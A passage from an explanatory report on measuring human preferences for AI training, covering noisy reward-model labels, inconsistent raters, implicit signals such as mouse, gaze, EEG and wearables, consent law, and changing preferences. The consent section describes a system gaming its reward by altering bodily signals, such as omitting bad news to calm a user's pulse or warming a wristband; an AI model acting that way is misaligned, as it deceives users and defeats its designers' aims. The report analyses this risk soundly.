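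Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain why. Suppose 90% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, so the fitted gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If someone swaps a random fifth of the labels, the recorded share for A becomes

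$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

and the gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The gap has more than halved, but A still scores higher, so accuracy counts the pair as correct. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong and the errors are random, enough data will leave every pair in the right order.

If every gap shrank in the same proportion, a developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. But in Wu's experiment, the damage depended on which pairs were swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People are also most likely to be unsure about close pairs, so errors in real data may be concentrated where they do the most harm.

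A corrupted reward model can also seem to work well. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, as expected, since such labels contain no information. Yet the model's own score for its pick kept rising as it chose from more replies, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of 8. Wu showed that a developer who watches only accuracy and the model's own scores could miss errors on this scale, though he didn't show that real datasets contain them.

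### When an answer isn't a preference

Wrong labels can come from people who had no preference to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse. He found in 1964 that people's answers on some political issues had little relation to their answers to the same questions at other times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues sort answers into four classes and apply this classification to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

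| Class | Meaning | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever seems relevant | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the item or misunderstood the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
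| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases because their scores were inconsistent, which excluded stable preferences, so these counts don't mean that only one preference in 44 is genuine. They also assigned the classes by judgement, partly according to whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that criterion. The classes are useful because they call for different remedies, but 44 cases can't show how common each class is.

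In a larger comparison, most answers were fairly consistent, but a sizeable minority depended heavily on wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. A person's two ratings within a pair differed by 15 points or less in about 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

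The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't neutral noise. Part of the pattern could come from the scoring scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent raters might also remove people who are sincerely more lenient, and nobody has yet shown that removing them produces a better reward model.

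### Why averaging doesn't remove the effect of the question

The usual defence of noisy feedback is that errors cancel out across many answers. That works only for random errors. Write each answer as

$$\text{answer} = \text{preference} + \text{effect of the question} + \text{random error}.$$

Suppose the assistant asks a resident to rate a temperature of 20 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and the question mentions comfort but not the heating bill. Suppose also that this wording adds 10 points to every answer, while random error typically moves a single answer by 20 points in either direction. If the errors are independent, the typical random error in an average of 100 answers is 20/√100, or 2 points. With 10,000 answers it is 0.2 points. The wording still adds 10 points to the average, so collecting more answers only makes the assistant more confident in a score that is too high.

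Asking the question in two ways can expose the problem. If the average is 70 when the question mentions comfort and 56 when it mentions the bill, the wording accounts for the 14-point difference. But the two averages don't show which version is closer to what the resident wants, or whether the resident has a settled view that doesn't depend on the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better statistical models can help, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is, and that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. But no model can recover a preference the person never had, and a reliability estimate won't show that two people understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer with perfect consistency, and their disagreement will look like a conflict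 of values.

### Changing the question or training the rater

Researchers usually try to fit a preference model to the way people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead tried changing how people answer to fit the model. Participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle moving on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. There are at least two sensible ways to compare such clips: by partial return, which is the total points earned in the clip, or by regret, which is how far each decision fell short of the best one available. The two can disagree. For example, buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high return but may still have been a poor decision.

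The researchers tried to steer people towards one standard or the other in three ways. They showed some participants the relevant number for each clip (about 40 people per group) and trained others to calculate it (10 per group). For the rest (9 per group), they changed only the question. Instead of asking which path people preferred, they asked which had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

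Showing people the numbers clearly moved their choices towards the intended standard, and so did training them. Rewording the question had a small effect, which was statistically significant only for partial return. When people were trained on one task and then given a new one, the effect of training lasted for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to promote one standard significantly shifted choices towards a different one.

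When people's choices fitted the model more closely, the system didn't always learn better. After people had trained to use partial return, their choices fitted that model better, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying goals. That is plausible in their experiment, because they taught everyone the point values beforehand and could compare the results with them. Outside the laboratory, nobody has such a list. Training the thermostat's residents to judge each setting purely by comfort would make their answers more regular and easier to predict, but it could also erase some residents' concern for thrift. The training would then have shaped the preferences it was meant to help measure, and the better fit would make that influence hard to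 detect.

The same objection applies to a dialogue that suggests new features to consider. People can reasonably want help thinking, so a changed answer isn't proof of manipulation. Researchers could check by randomly giving people different suggestions. If people's definitions move towards the suggestions they received, the system is supplying much of the content. Asking again later, without the suggestions, would show whether people still hold the view.

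### A procedure for checking answers

Common quality checks compare a rater with other people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists two, agreement between annotators and agreement with "gold" labels that the designers chose. A person with a stable but unusual view can fail both checks, and someone with no view can pass them by guessing the popular answer. To check whether a preference is real, designers need to compare each person with themselves, which they can do in four steps.

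1. Repeat some items. Show a small share of them twice, some in the same words and some with the wording or the order of the options changed. Differences between identical questions suggest random error or the lack of a view, and consistent shifts after rewording point to the question. Repeats within one session should be far enough apart that people don't simply remember their answer, while differences over days or weeks may reflect a real change of mind. Even a few repeats are valuable, because two answers from one person can reveal things that single answers from two people can't.

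2. Allow "no preference". *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, let listeners choose "both good" or "both bad", which also captures something a forced choice between two voices would miss. Designers should then keep these answers. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties when they trained on pairwise choices, but a reward model can treat a tie as a 50–50 split and learn that the two options are close.

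3. Record confidence, separately from how much the person cares, since a resident can be certain of a slight preference. Low confidence marks the close comparisons, where Wu found wrong labels most damaging, so those are the best ones to ask about again.

4. Ask for reasons on a sample of items, after the person has chosen. The speech study locked each overall choice before asking detailed questions, so that people couldn't revise it to match their explanations. Keeping both options and the original choice on screen should reduce the confusion that Wu exploited. Since people sometimes invent reasons, an explanation can't prove why they chose as they did, but it can show that they misread the question. If one resident picked 20 degrees for tonight and another thought the assistant was asking about the whole winter, it should ask them both again before treating their answers as a disagreement.

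## Inferring preferences from behaviour, the body and the brain

Asking people about their preferences only works if they answer, and most don't. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers of search engines and recommender systems got round this by learning from clicks, a kind of implicit feedback, which is evidence of preference that people give without being asked. Chatbot users rarely click, so researchers have turned to mouse movements, gaze, pulse, skin and brain activity.

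These signals arrive continuously and take no effort to give, and question wording can't bias them because no question is asked. But sensors don't measure preferences directly, so a system has to infer them, and each inference can fail in its own way.

### From sensor to value

Suppose each resident wears a wristband that sends their skin temperature to the thermostat assistant. One evening, with the heating at 17 degrees, a resident's skin temperature falls. The assistant infers that the resident feels cold, would prefer 20 degrees, and values comfort more than thrift.

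| Inference | Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| From signal to state: the skin has cooled, so the resident feels cold | Skin on the wrist cools mainly when people feel cold | The resident has just washed their hands, or the band is loose |
| From state to preference: the resident feels cold, so they would prefer 20 | People want to leave this state, and the heating is the remedy they want | The window is open, or the resident would rather be cold than pay more |
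| From preference to value: the resident prefers 20, so they put comfort above thrift | The preference has one likely explanation | The resident has a fever, or is expecting a guest |

If each inference were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 51% of the time.

Some states are also weak evidence of preference, even when a system decodes them correctly. One example is arousal, which is how alert or excited the body is. A person enjoying a horror film and a person hating it may both have a racing heart and sweaty palms. The missing information is valence, the psychological term for whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2022), in *Contradicted by the Brain*, note that researchers have mainly used the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat, to detect arousal, although newer neural networks can also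 infer valence from it.

Designers can train a model to predict people's stated preferences directly from behavioural or physiological signals, without first decoding an emotional state. This approach needs no theory of emotion, but the model can learn only from those statements, including any mistakes in them.

### Reading emotion from faces

Researchers have long disputed whether a person's emotions can be inferred from their face. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued from cross-cultural research that people everywhere recognise the same expressions of happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. This theory, which gives each emotion a core facial configuration, dominated early research on emotion, according to *From seeing to showing*. *When You're Smiling* explains that its supporters attribute departures from the core configuration to culture, social rules about what to show,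 or attempts to hide a feeling. If they are right, a camera could detect anger from a scowl, at least when the person isn't hiding their feelings.

A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disputed that emotions can be reliably inferred from facial movements. It concluded that people express the same emotion in different ways, and that similar facial movements can accompany different emotions. Inferring anger from a scowl on camera requires that angry people usually scowl (reliability) and that people who aren't angry seldom do (specificity). People who scowl while concentrating on a crossword, for example, reduce specificity.

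*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. When other people judged the emotion in each photograph, their answers also depended on whether they had read the scenario. Actors pose, so the photographs don't show what faces do when people feel an emotion. But actors want an audience to understand them, so one might expect them to rely on stereotypes more than other people do.

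Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, say the matter is still under debate. They argue that people express emotion with the whole body, in movement and in context, which a still photograph of a face leaves out. A system that knew the situation and one person's habits might therefore do better than a general-purpose emotion reader, but it would still have to work out what the person was angry about. A resident who scowls when the heating comes on may dislike the warmth, the noise of the boiler or the news on television.

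### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues predicted choices directly, without naming emotions. They recruited 83 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the data from 59. Each worker chose a topic, asked language models at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. The main test used 695 comparisons, in which the worker saw two models' replies side by side and said which was better. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

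The researchers then trained models to predict the worker's choice, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and replies | 55% |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% |

Workers tended to spend longer on replies they liked and to read more of them. They had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll through a long reply, so mouse movements tracked their reading. For short replies, the model relied more on gaze. Reading behaviour is only loose evidence of preference, because people also linger over confusing sentences, and workers read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one regardless of content.

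The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. When they kept every feature, accuracy was 61%. The gain over text alone is therefore likely between six and nine percentage points.

Chang and colleagues also used these predictions to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 before and after training. The average score rose by 0.12 with predictions from text and by 0.35 with predictions from mouse data without gaze data. Adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, although it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. They suspect that the model had fitted noise in the webcam data.

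More surprisingly, training on the workers' own stated choices raised the score by only 0.11. This doesn't show that mouse data is a better guide to what people want than their stated choices, because the stated choices came without confidence estimates and the researchers had to use a different training method for them. The score also came from a language model, and the workers themselves might have preferred the replies produced by training on their stated choices.

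Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used predicted gaze instead of recording real readers. They took models that predict how long readers will look at each word and fed the predictions into a reward model along with the text. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one set of human preferences and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another. The improvement suggests that typical reading patterns help a reward model judge a text. But the predicted gaze depends only on the text, so it is the same for every reader and can't help a system learn that one user likes long explanations and another doesn't.

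### How a noisy channel hides a firm preference

A sensor and its decoder sometimes reverse a person's answer. Like the labels Wu swapped, these random flips shrink the gap that the Bradley–Terry model fits between two scores. Suppose a resident always prefers 20 degrees to 17. If 10% of the labels are flipped, 20 degrees wins 90% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is about 2.20. If 40% are flipped, it wins only 60% and the gap falls to about 0.41, so the same firm preference looks weak.

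This matters most when people's channels differ in quality. Suppose the first resident has the good wristband, and a second resident, who always prefers 17, has one that flips 40% of the labels. Then 90% of the first resident's labels favour 20, as do 40% of the second's. With equal numbers of labels from each, 65% of the pooled labels favour 20, although the two residents are evenly split. The resident with the better sensor therefore gets more influence over the temperature.

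If designers know the flip rate, they can correct for it. Let q be the recorded share for an option and f the flip rate. The true share is

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-2f}.$$

With q at 0.6 and f at 0.4, p is 1, as it should be. But the correction is sensitive to errors in f and q. If the designers think the flip rate is 30%, they get 0.75 and conclude that the resident chooses 17 a quarter of the time. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies any sampling error by five, so a record that is 2 percentage points off gives an estimate 10 points off. To learn each person's flip rate, designers need some trustworthy answers from that person, but stated choices also contain errors.

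Even if each label has a 40% chance of being flipped, the majority of 101 independent labels on the same choice would match the user's real favourite about 98% of the time. But more labels can't correct a consistent bias, whether it comes from a leading question or a user's habit. If a user always reads slowly when a reply confuses them, a system that treats longer reading time as approval will mistake their confusion for approval every time.

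### Brain responses to mistakes

When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential. Researchers detect it with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to record brain activity. The response is involuntary, so a robot could in principle learn from a person who only watches it.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used EEG to help train a simulated robot arm to move a can past several obstacles. They trained a decoder to detect errors using EEG from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment. For most people, the decoder was right 70–90% of the time. The arm's reward for each movement included one minus the decoded probability of an error, along with signals from the task itself.

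By the end of training, the arm with the brain-based reward succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm rewarded only for finishing and penalised for collisions never succeeded, and one with a detailed hand-made reward succeeded in 54% of attempts. Kim and colleagues describe the brain-based and hand-made rewards as comparable, although their success rates differ by 15 percentage points and results varied widely between runs.

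The experiment shows that a robot can learn from an error signal about as noisy as real EEG. The researchers also suggest that the brain-trained arm took less direct routes because people like robots to keep clear of obstacles, but the experiment can't support that explanation because nobody watched the simulated arm. They replayed old recordings, so the simulation presumably had to determine whether each movement was an error, while the recordings added realistic noise.

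Detectors of this kind face a further difficulty when errors are rare. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 movements, of which 100 are errors, and a detector correctly classifies 80% of the errors and 80% of the correct movements.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 errors | 80 | 20 |
| 900 correct movements | 180 | 720 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms (31%) are true, so a robot that abandoned a movement after each alarm would mostly abandon correct ones. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since 720 of the 740 movements without one are correct.

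Waiting for a second alarm makes detection more reliable. If the robot repeats every movement and the detector's mistakes are independent, 64 of the errors and 36 of the correct movements set off two alarms, so 64% of double alarms indicate real errors. But the mistakes may not be independent. Someone who expects a robot to take the shortest route might react each time it takes a longer one, even if they would prefer the longer route once they knew the reason.

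Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines infrared light through the forehead to track changes in blood flow in the brain. Twenty-five people watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games while the quality of play varied. The researchers trained classifiers on these recordings to tell good play from bad, and measured them by the F1 score, which combines the share of bad play that a classifier detects with the share of play it labels bad that is actually bad.

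Classifiers trained and tested on the same person scored 0.79. Those tested on a new person scored between 0.44 and 0.54, where chance was 0.50. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training set raised the range only to 0.52–0.57. The 0.79 may itself be too high, because the classifiers worked on overlapping stretches of data, each a few seconds long. If neighbouring stretches were split between the training and test sets, some of the test data was also used for training.

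Blood flow also lags behind events by five to seven seconds. A game character can make many moves in that time, so the system has to infer which one the viewer was reacting to. The labels recorded how well the agent played, so predicting them accurately shows that the signal reflects performance. This may differ from the viewer's preference, since someone who finds crashes funny might prefer the bad play.

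### Preferences the reader may not have

An experiment on people reading film reviews has a similar gap between label and preference. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG recordings from 12 people who read about 400 sentences and judged each as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers paired the sentences and counted the more positive one in each pair as preferred. A model given only the text picked that sentence 79.3% of the time. Adding the EEG raised this to 82.9%, while adding random noise of the same size lowered it to 75.4%, so the recordings contained relevant information.

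That information concerned the sentence's tone. A reader who hated a film can recognise that a review of it is positive, but may prefer a negative one. Harada and Oseki then used the decoded "preferences" to train GPT-2-large, an old language model, and it learned to write positive reviews. Given the opening of a dismissive review, it often switched midway to praising the film. This met the experiment's goal, but it isn't what someone wants when they ask a chatbot whether a film is worth seeing.

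When people are startled or afraid, their bodies divert blood from the skin, and the pulse in a fingertip gets smaller. In an older experiment, *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) had four people drive around a simulated maze for about 20 minutes each while a sensor on one finger recorded this change. They trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse from the driver's view. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19.

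The network's prediction then became part of the reward for a self-driving car in the same maze:

$$\text{reward} = \lambda \times \text{task reward} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{predicted pulse size}.$$

The task reward might be for speed or reaching a goal. With a suitable λ, the car learned faster than from either part alone and crashed less often while learning. The predicted pulse helped because it shrank as the car approached a wall, giving a warning before the collision.

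Fear is therefore a useful warning about crashes, but calm isn't a general measure of what people want. Inferring the drivers' preferences from their state worked because all four presumably wanted to avoid the walls. On a rollercoaster, the same reward would favour the dullest ride. The main results also came from one driver's model. McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' models, but four people are too few to show how much drivers differ.

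### Wearables and the temperature of a room

Body signals are more likely to be useful for heating, because skin temperature is closely related to what the system controls. The standard way to set a building's temperature is the predicted mean vote, a model of how warm or cold a typical group will feel. Research cited in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) found that it correctly predicts an individual's sensation only 33% of the time. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) reports that models fitted to one person outperform the predicted mean vote by more than 30–50%.

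*Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* (Spanodimitriou, Ejaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 117 studies that used body-worn sensors. Two thirds measured skin temperature, and 59% measured heart rate. Among the studies that built classifiers, median accuracy was about 90% when researchers tested a model on people whose data had been used to train it, and 85% when they tested it on new people. This drop is much smaller than the one for blood flow in the brain. But the median study had only 16 participants, and most studies took place in laboratories, without everyday activities such as climbing stairs or cooking.

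High accuracy can also be misleading. If a resident answers "no change" in 70% of surveys, a program that always predicts "no change" is right 70% of the time but never predicts when the resident wants a warmer room. Hirsch and colleagues found this problem in cohort models, which group similar people so that a newcomer needs to answer few or no questions, rather than the 60 to 200 that a personal model needs from each person.

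They retested the idea on data from 20 people over six months and from 72 people over four weeks. The second group wore smartwatches and rings, and received a prompt on their watches seven times a day to say whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or neither. The cohort models were no more accurate than always predicting the most common answer. On a score that gives the three answers equal weight, they did worse than random guesses made in the right proportions. One of the researchers, Matias Quintana, was also the first author of the original study that reported a benefit.

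The result is evidence against cohort models, but it doesn't show that personal models fail. It also means that a figure such as 90% should be compared with the share of the most common answer.

Only five of the 117 studies used these systems to adjust conditions in a building, and Spanodimitriou and colleagues list handling several occupants among the unsolved problems. *Personal comfort models based on a 6‐month experiment* points out that designers can pool the outputs of personal models to predict what a group will prefer. The assistant could then forecast how many of the five residents want the room warmer, but it would still have no way to decide between them.

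### When the brain response and the answer disagree

In most of these experiments, researchers judged a signal by how well it matched a label, but Davis and colleagues looked for cases where a person's brain activity and report differed. They recruited 31 volunteers at the University of Helsinki, fitted them with EEG caps and showed them 240 computer-generated faces, half male and half female. The faces appeared in random order at two per second, in batches of 60. The volunteers counted the faces they found attractive, and after each batch they picked those faces from a page of small pictures. Each face appeared six times during the session. The researchers scored every face from 0 to 3 for each volunteer, based on how often that volunteer had picked it.

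The first analysis tested whether the EEG could predict a person's own scores. The decoder did better than chance for 28 of the 31 people. The article gives the decoder's average area under the curve (AUC) as 0.70 in one place and 0.66 in another. For two classes, AUC is the probability that a decoder ranks a random member of the higher class above a random member of the lower one, so guessing would give 0.5.

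The second analysis used only faces that each person had never picked. Davis and colleagues ranked all the faces by their popularity in the group, then tested whether a decoder could use a person's EEG to distinguish unpicked faces in the top third from those in the bottom third. They couldn't test six people, who had either picked every face at least once or left no popular faces unpicked. Among the other 25, the decoder beat chance for 13. Its average AUC was 0.66 for those 13 and 0.60 for all 25. At the usual 5% threshold, luck alone would produce about one success in 25, so the effect is very probably real.

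Davis and colleagues conclude that brain responses can contradict what people say they like. The finding has several other explanations.

- The person liked the face but chose not to pick it, perhaps because of social pressure or because it wasn't their "type". Davis and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.
- The person recognised a face that others would find attractive without being attracted to it. Davis and colleagues mention this too.
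- The person liked the face slightly, but not enough to pick it. A yes-or-no choice hides such differences, and a finer scale would have revealed them without any EEG.
- The person was searching for attractive faces at high speed, and the brain reacted to anything that resembled a target. For someone attracted only to women, the popular faces they hadn't picked may have been mostly women and the unpopular ones mostly men. The decoder could then have separated the faces by sex.

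The location of the EEG changes counts against treating the two results as the same kind of liking. Faces that people picked changed the EEG at both the front and the back of the head, whereas popular faces they hadn't picked changed it only at the back. This difference fits recognition or partial resemblance at least as well as hidden attraction, though it doesn't rule out hidden attraction.

The person's report should therefore take precedence by default. In the first analysis, the decoder learned to recognise liking from people's own reports, so its output gives no independent grounds for overruling them. In the second, the labels came from other people's taste, so a system that relied on the signal would replace an individual's stated preference with the majority's instead of personalising.

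The signal may be useful when people have a reason to hide what they like or answer carelessly. But even a hidden liking doesn't determine what the system should do. Someone trying to give up smoking may respond strongly to a picture of a cigarette and sincerely prefer not to see one. When the signal and a person's answer disagree, it is best to ask again, in private and with a finer scale. If the 13 people then rated the popular faces higher than the unpopular ones, the signal would have revealed something about their own taste; otherwise, it probably reflected something else.

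### Consent, manipulation and the law

People can't give meaningful consent to an inference they don't know is possible. Davis and colleagues make this point about their own results, noting that a volunteer might share EEG data on the assumption that it couldn't reveal unspoken preferences. The same data can reveal conditions such as epilepsy and identify a person across services. A resident who agrees to wear a wristband for the heating hasn't obviously agreed to let the assistant work out when they are ill or afraid. Asking for consent to each kind of inference, as well as to the recording, would make the choice clearer.

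The most ordinary signals are the easiest to collect covertly. Any website can record mouse movements, whereas people would notice an EEG cap. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without permission.

A system that learns from bodily signals can also raise its reward by changing the body instead of serving the person. If a chatbot's reward rises when the user's pulse is calm, it may learn to leave out bad news. If the thermostat assistant's reward depends on skin temperature at the wrist, warming the wristband works as well as warming the room. McDuff and Kapoor's car could not do this, because its reward came from a fixed network and no live driver was present. Chang and colleagues envisage a continuous loop in which better replies attract more users, whose behaviour trains the next model. In their single round of training,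 the mouse-based method made replies shorter, so there was no sign of padding to keep people reading. A loop that ran for months would give a model more chances to learn such behaviour.

Designers can reduce the incentive by having the system learn from recorded signals and then freezing the result, or by using live signals only to decide when to ask a question. Both options lose some of the speed that makes implicit feedback attractive.

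Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, it requires anyone using emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. Its recitals count satisfaction as an emotion but exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. An employer could therefore break the law by using webcams to infer whether staff were satisfied with a chatbot's replies, but probably not by using wristbands to detect that they were cold. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also applies to such personal data, but Davis and colleagues doubt that it solves the problem of consent when neither side understands what the data could reveal.

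Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, but define it differently. California's 2024 law covers measurements of nerves throughout the body, but not information inferred from non-neural data, which seems to exclude mouse movements. Colorado's 2024 law applies only to data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. Connecticut's rules, in force since July 2026, cover only the central nervous system. A company could therefore have different duties depending on whether it inferred the same preference from an EEG cap, a sweat sensor or a mouse, although the person may care mainly about what the company has learned.

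## Dealing with preferences that change with context and time

A resident sets the heating to 17 degrees on Monday and 20 on Thursday. The right response depends on why the two choices differ, which the log doesn't show. The resident may have pressed a button on Monday without much thought, or come home on Thursday with a cold. They may have learned on Wednesday that the landlord pays for the heating, and changed their mind. Or the assistant may have been warming the room by a fraction of a degree each evening, until 17 began to feel cold.

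| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers differ even minutes apart, mostly between close options, and no known circumstance predicts them | Average repeated answers and treat the preference as weak |
| Missing context | The choice reverses whenever some circumstance does | Record the circumstance, or ask about it, and use it to predict |
| A considered change of mind | The new choice lasts, and the person still endorses it after seeing both answers | Follow the new preference and give older data less weight |
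| Change caused by the system | People randomly assigned to different versions of the system come to prefer different things | Don't count the change as a success, and find out whether the person wanted it |

These causes can overlap. If the resident changes their mind after the assistant tells them who pays for the heating, the change comes from both reflection and the system's influence. The resident's explanation doesn't settle the cause, since experiments on choice blindness show that people can sincerely defend choices they never made.

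### What repeated answers can show

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish people who are firmly split from people who are all wavering. People who don't care, and pick an option only because the form requires it, can produce the same data.

Asking the same people the same question twice separates firm disagreement from wavering. Suppose residents of a large block of flats choose between two options, and option A wins 60% of the time. Two answers from different residents disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, whatever the cause. Two answers from the same resident never disagree if everyone has a firm preference, but disagree 48% of the time if everyone picks A with a probability of 60% each time. Subtracting the same-resident rate from the different-resident rate gives 48 percentage points if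 preferences are firm and zero if residents waver, so the difference measures how much of the disagreement lasts. Adding a "no preference" button shows how many people don't care.

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a decision rule. If many people press "no preference", the system should ask more questions or hold back. If few do but the disagreement lasts, it should personalise. Otherwise, it should treat the disagreement as noise and average the answers. In simulations with 512 ordinary answers per question, up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the "no preference" button were enough extra data to pick the right response reliably. But they built the simulated data to match their theory, and their worst-case guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated pairs for 95% confidence about a single question of this kind.

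The same subtraction works for one person over time. If a resident contradicts themselves on 10% of questions repeated within an evening and 30% of questions repeated a week apart, noise explains about 10 points, and something that differed between the evenings explains the other 20. This assumes that the resident is equally careless on both evenings and doesn't remember their earlier answers. Designers can't replace the repeated questions with a questionnaire about the rater, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent they were.

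### How often people change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how stable people's answers are on a serious moral question. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the facts and patients in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

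On average, participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less so when the facts were evenly balanced.

Keswani and colleagues also estimated how difficult each comparison was for each person. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the person's other answers and took a small gap between the two patients' scores as a sign of difficulty. People answered difficult comparisons less consistently. People who relied on more of the facts were also less consistent, and people who took longer to answer were too, to a lesser extent.

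The link between instability and difficulty doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the instability isn't just random noise. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts more random reversals between close options. In addition, someone who answers carelessly gets smaller fitted gaps between options, which makes every comparison look difficult for them.

Prediction errors are better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, then divided participants by how steady their answers were and how well their session models agreed. Of the 404 people, 147 were steady on both measures and 153 were unsteady on both. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady group. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers,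 although it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

Noise in people's answers could by itself explain those differences. But constant noise would make later answers no harder to predict than earlier ones, and for the unsteady group, prediction errors rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was significant for three of the four training sessions tested. Either these people's standards drifted in little more than a week, or they answered more carelessly as the study went on.

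Even people whose answers stayed steady came to rely on fewer facts. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow the change if it came from reflection and probably ignore it if it came from fatigue, but that choices alone don't show which it was. The participants were members of the public judging invented patients, so doctors might be either more consistent or less consistent than they were.

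*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a much smaller retest, which used people's own chatbot queries. People compared two replies to the same query, one of which drew on stored memories about them. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance, although it fits the kidney results. The researchers then trained and tested their model only on strong preferences, which gave them cleaner data but leaves open how well the model handles slight ones.

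### Learning a spread of scores

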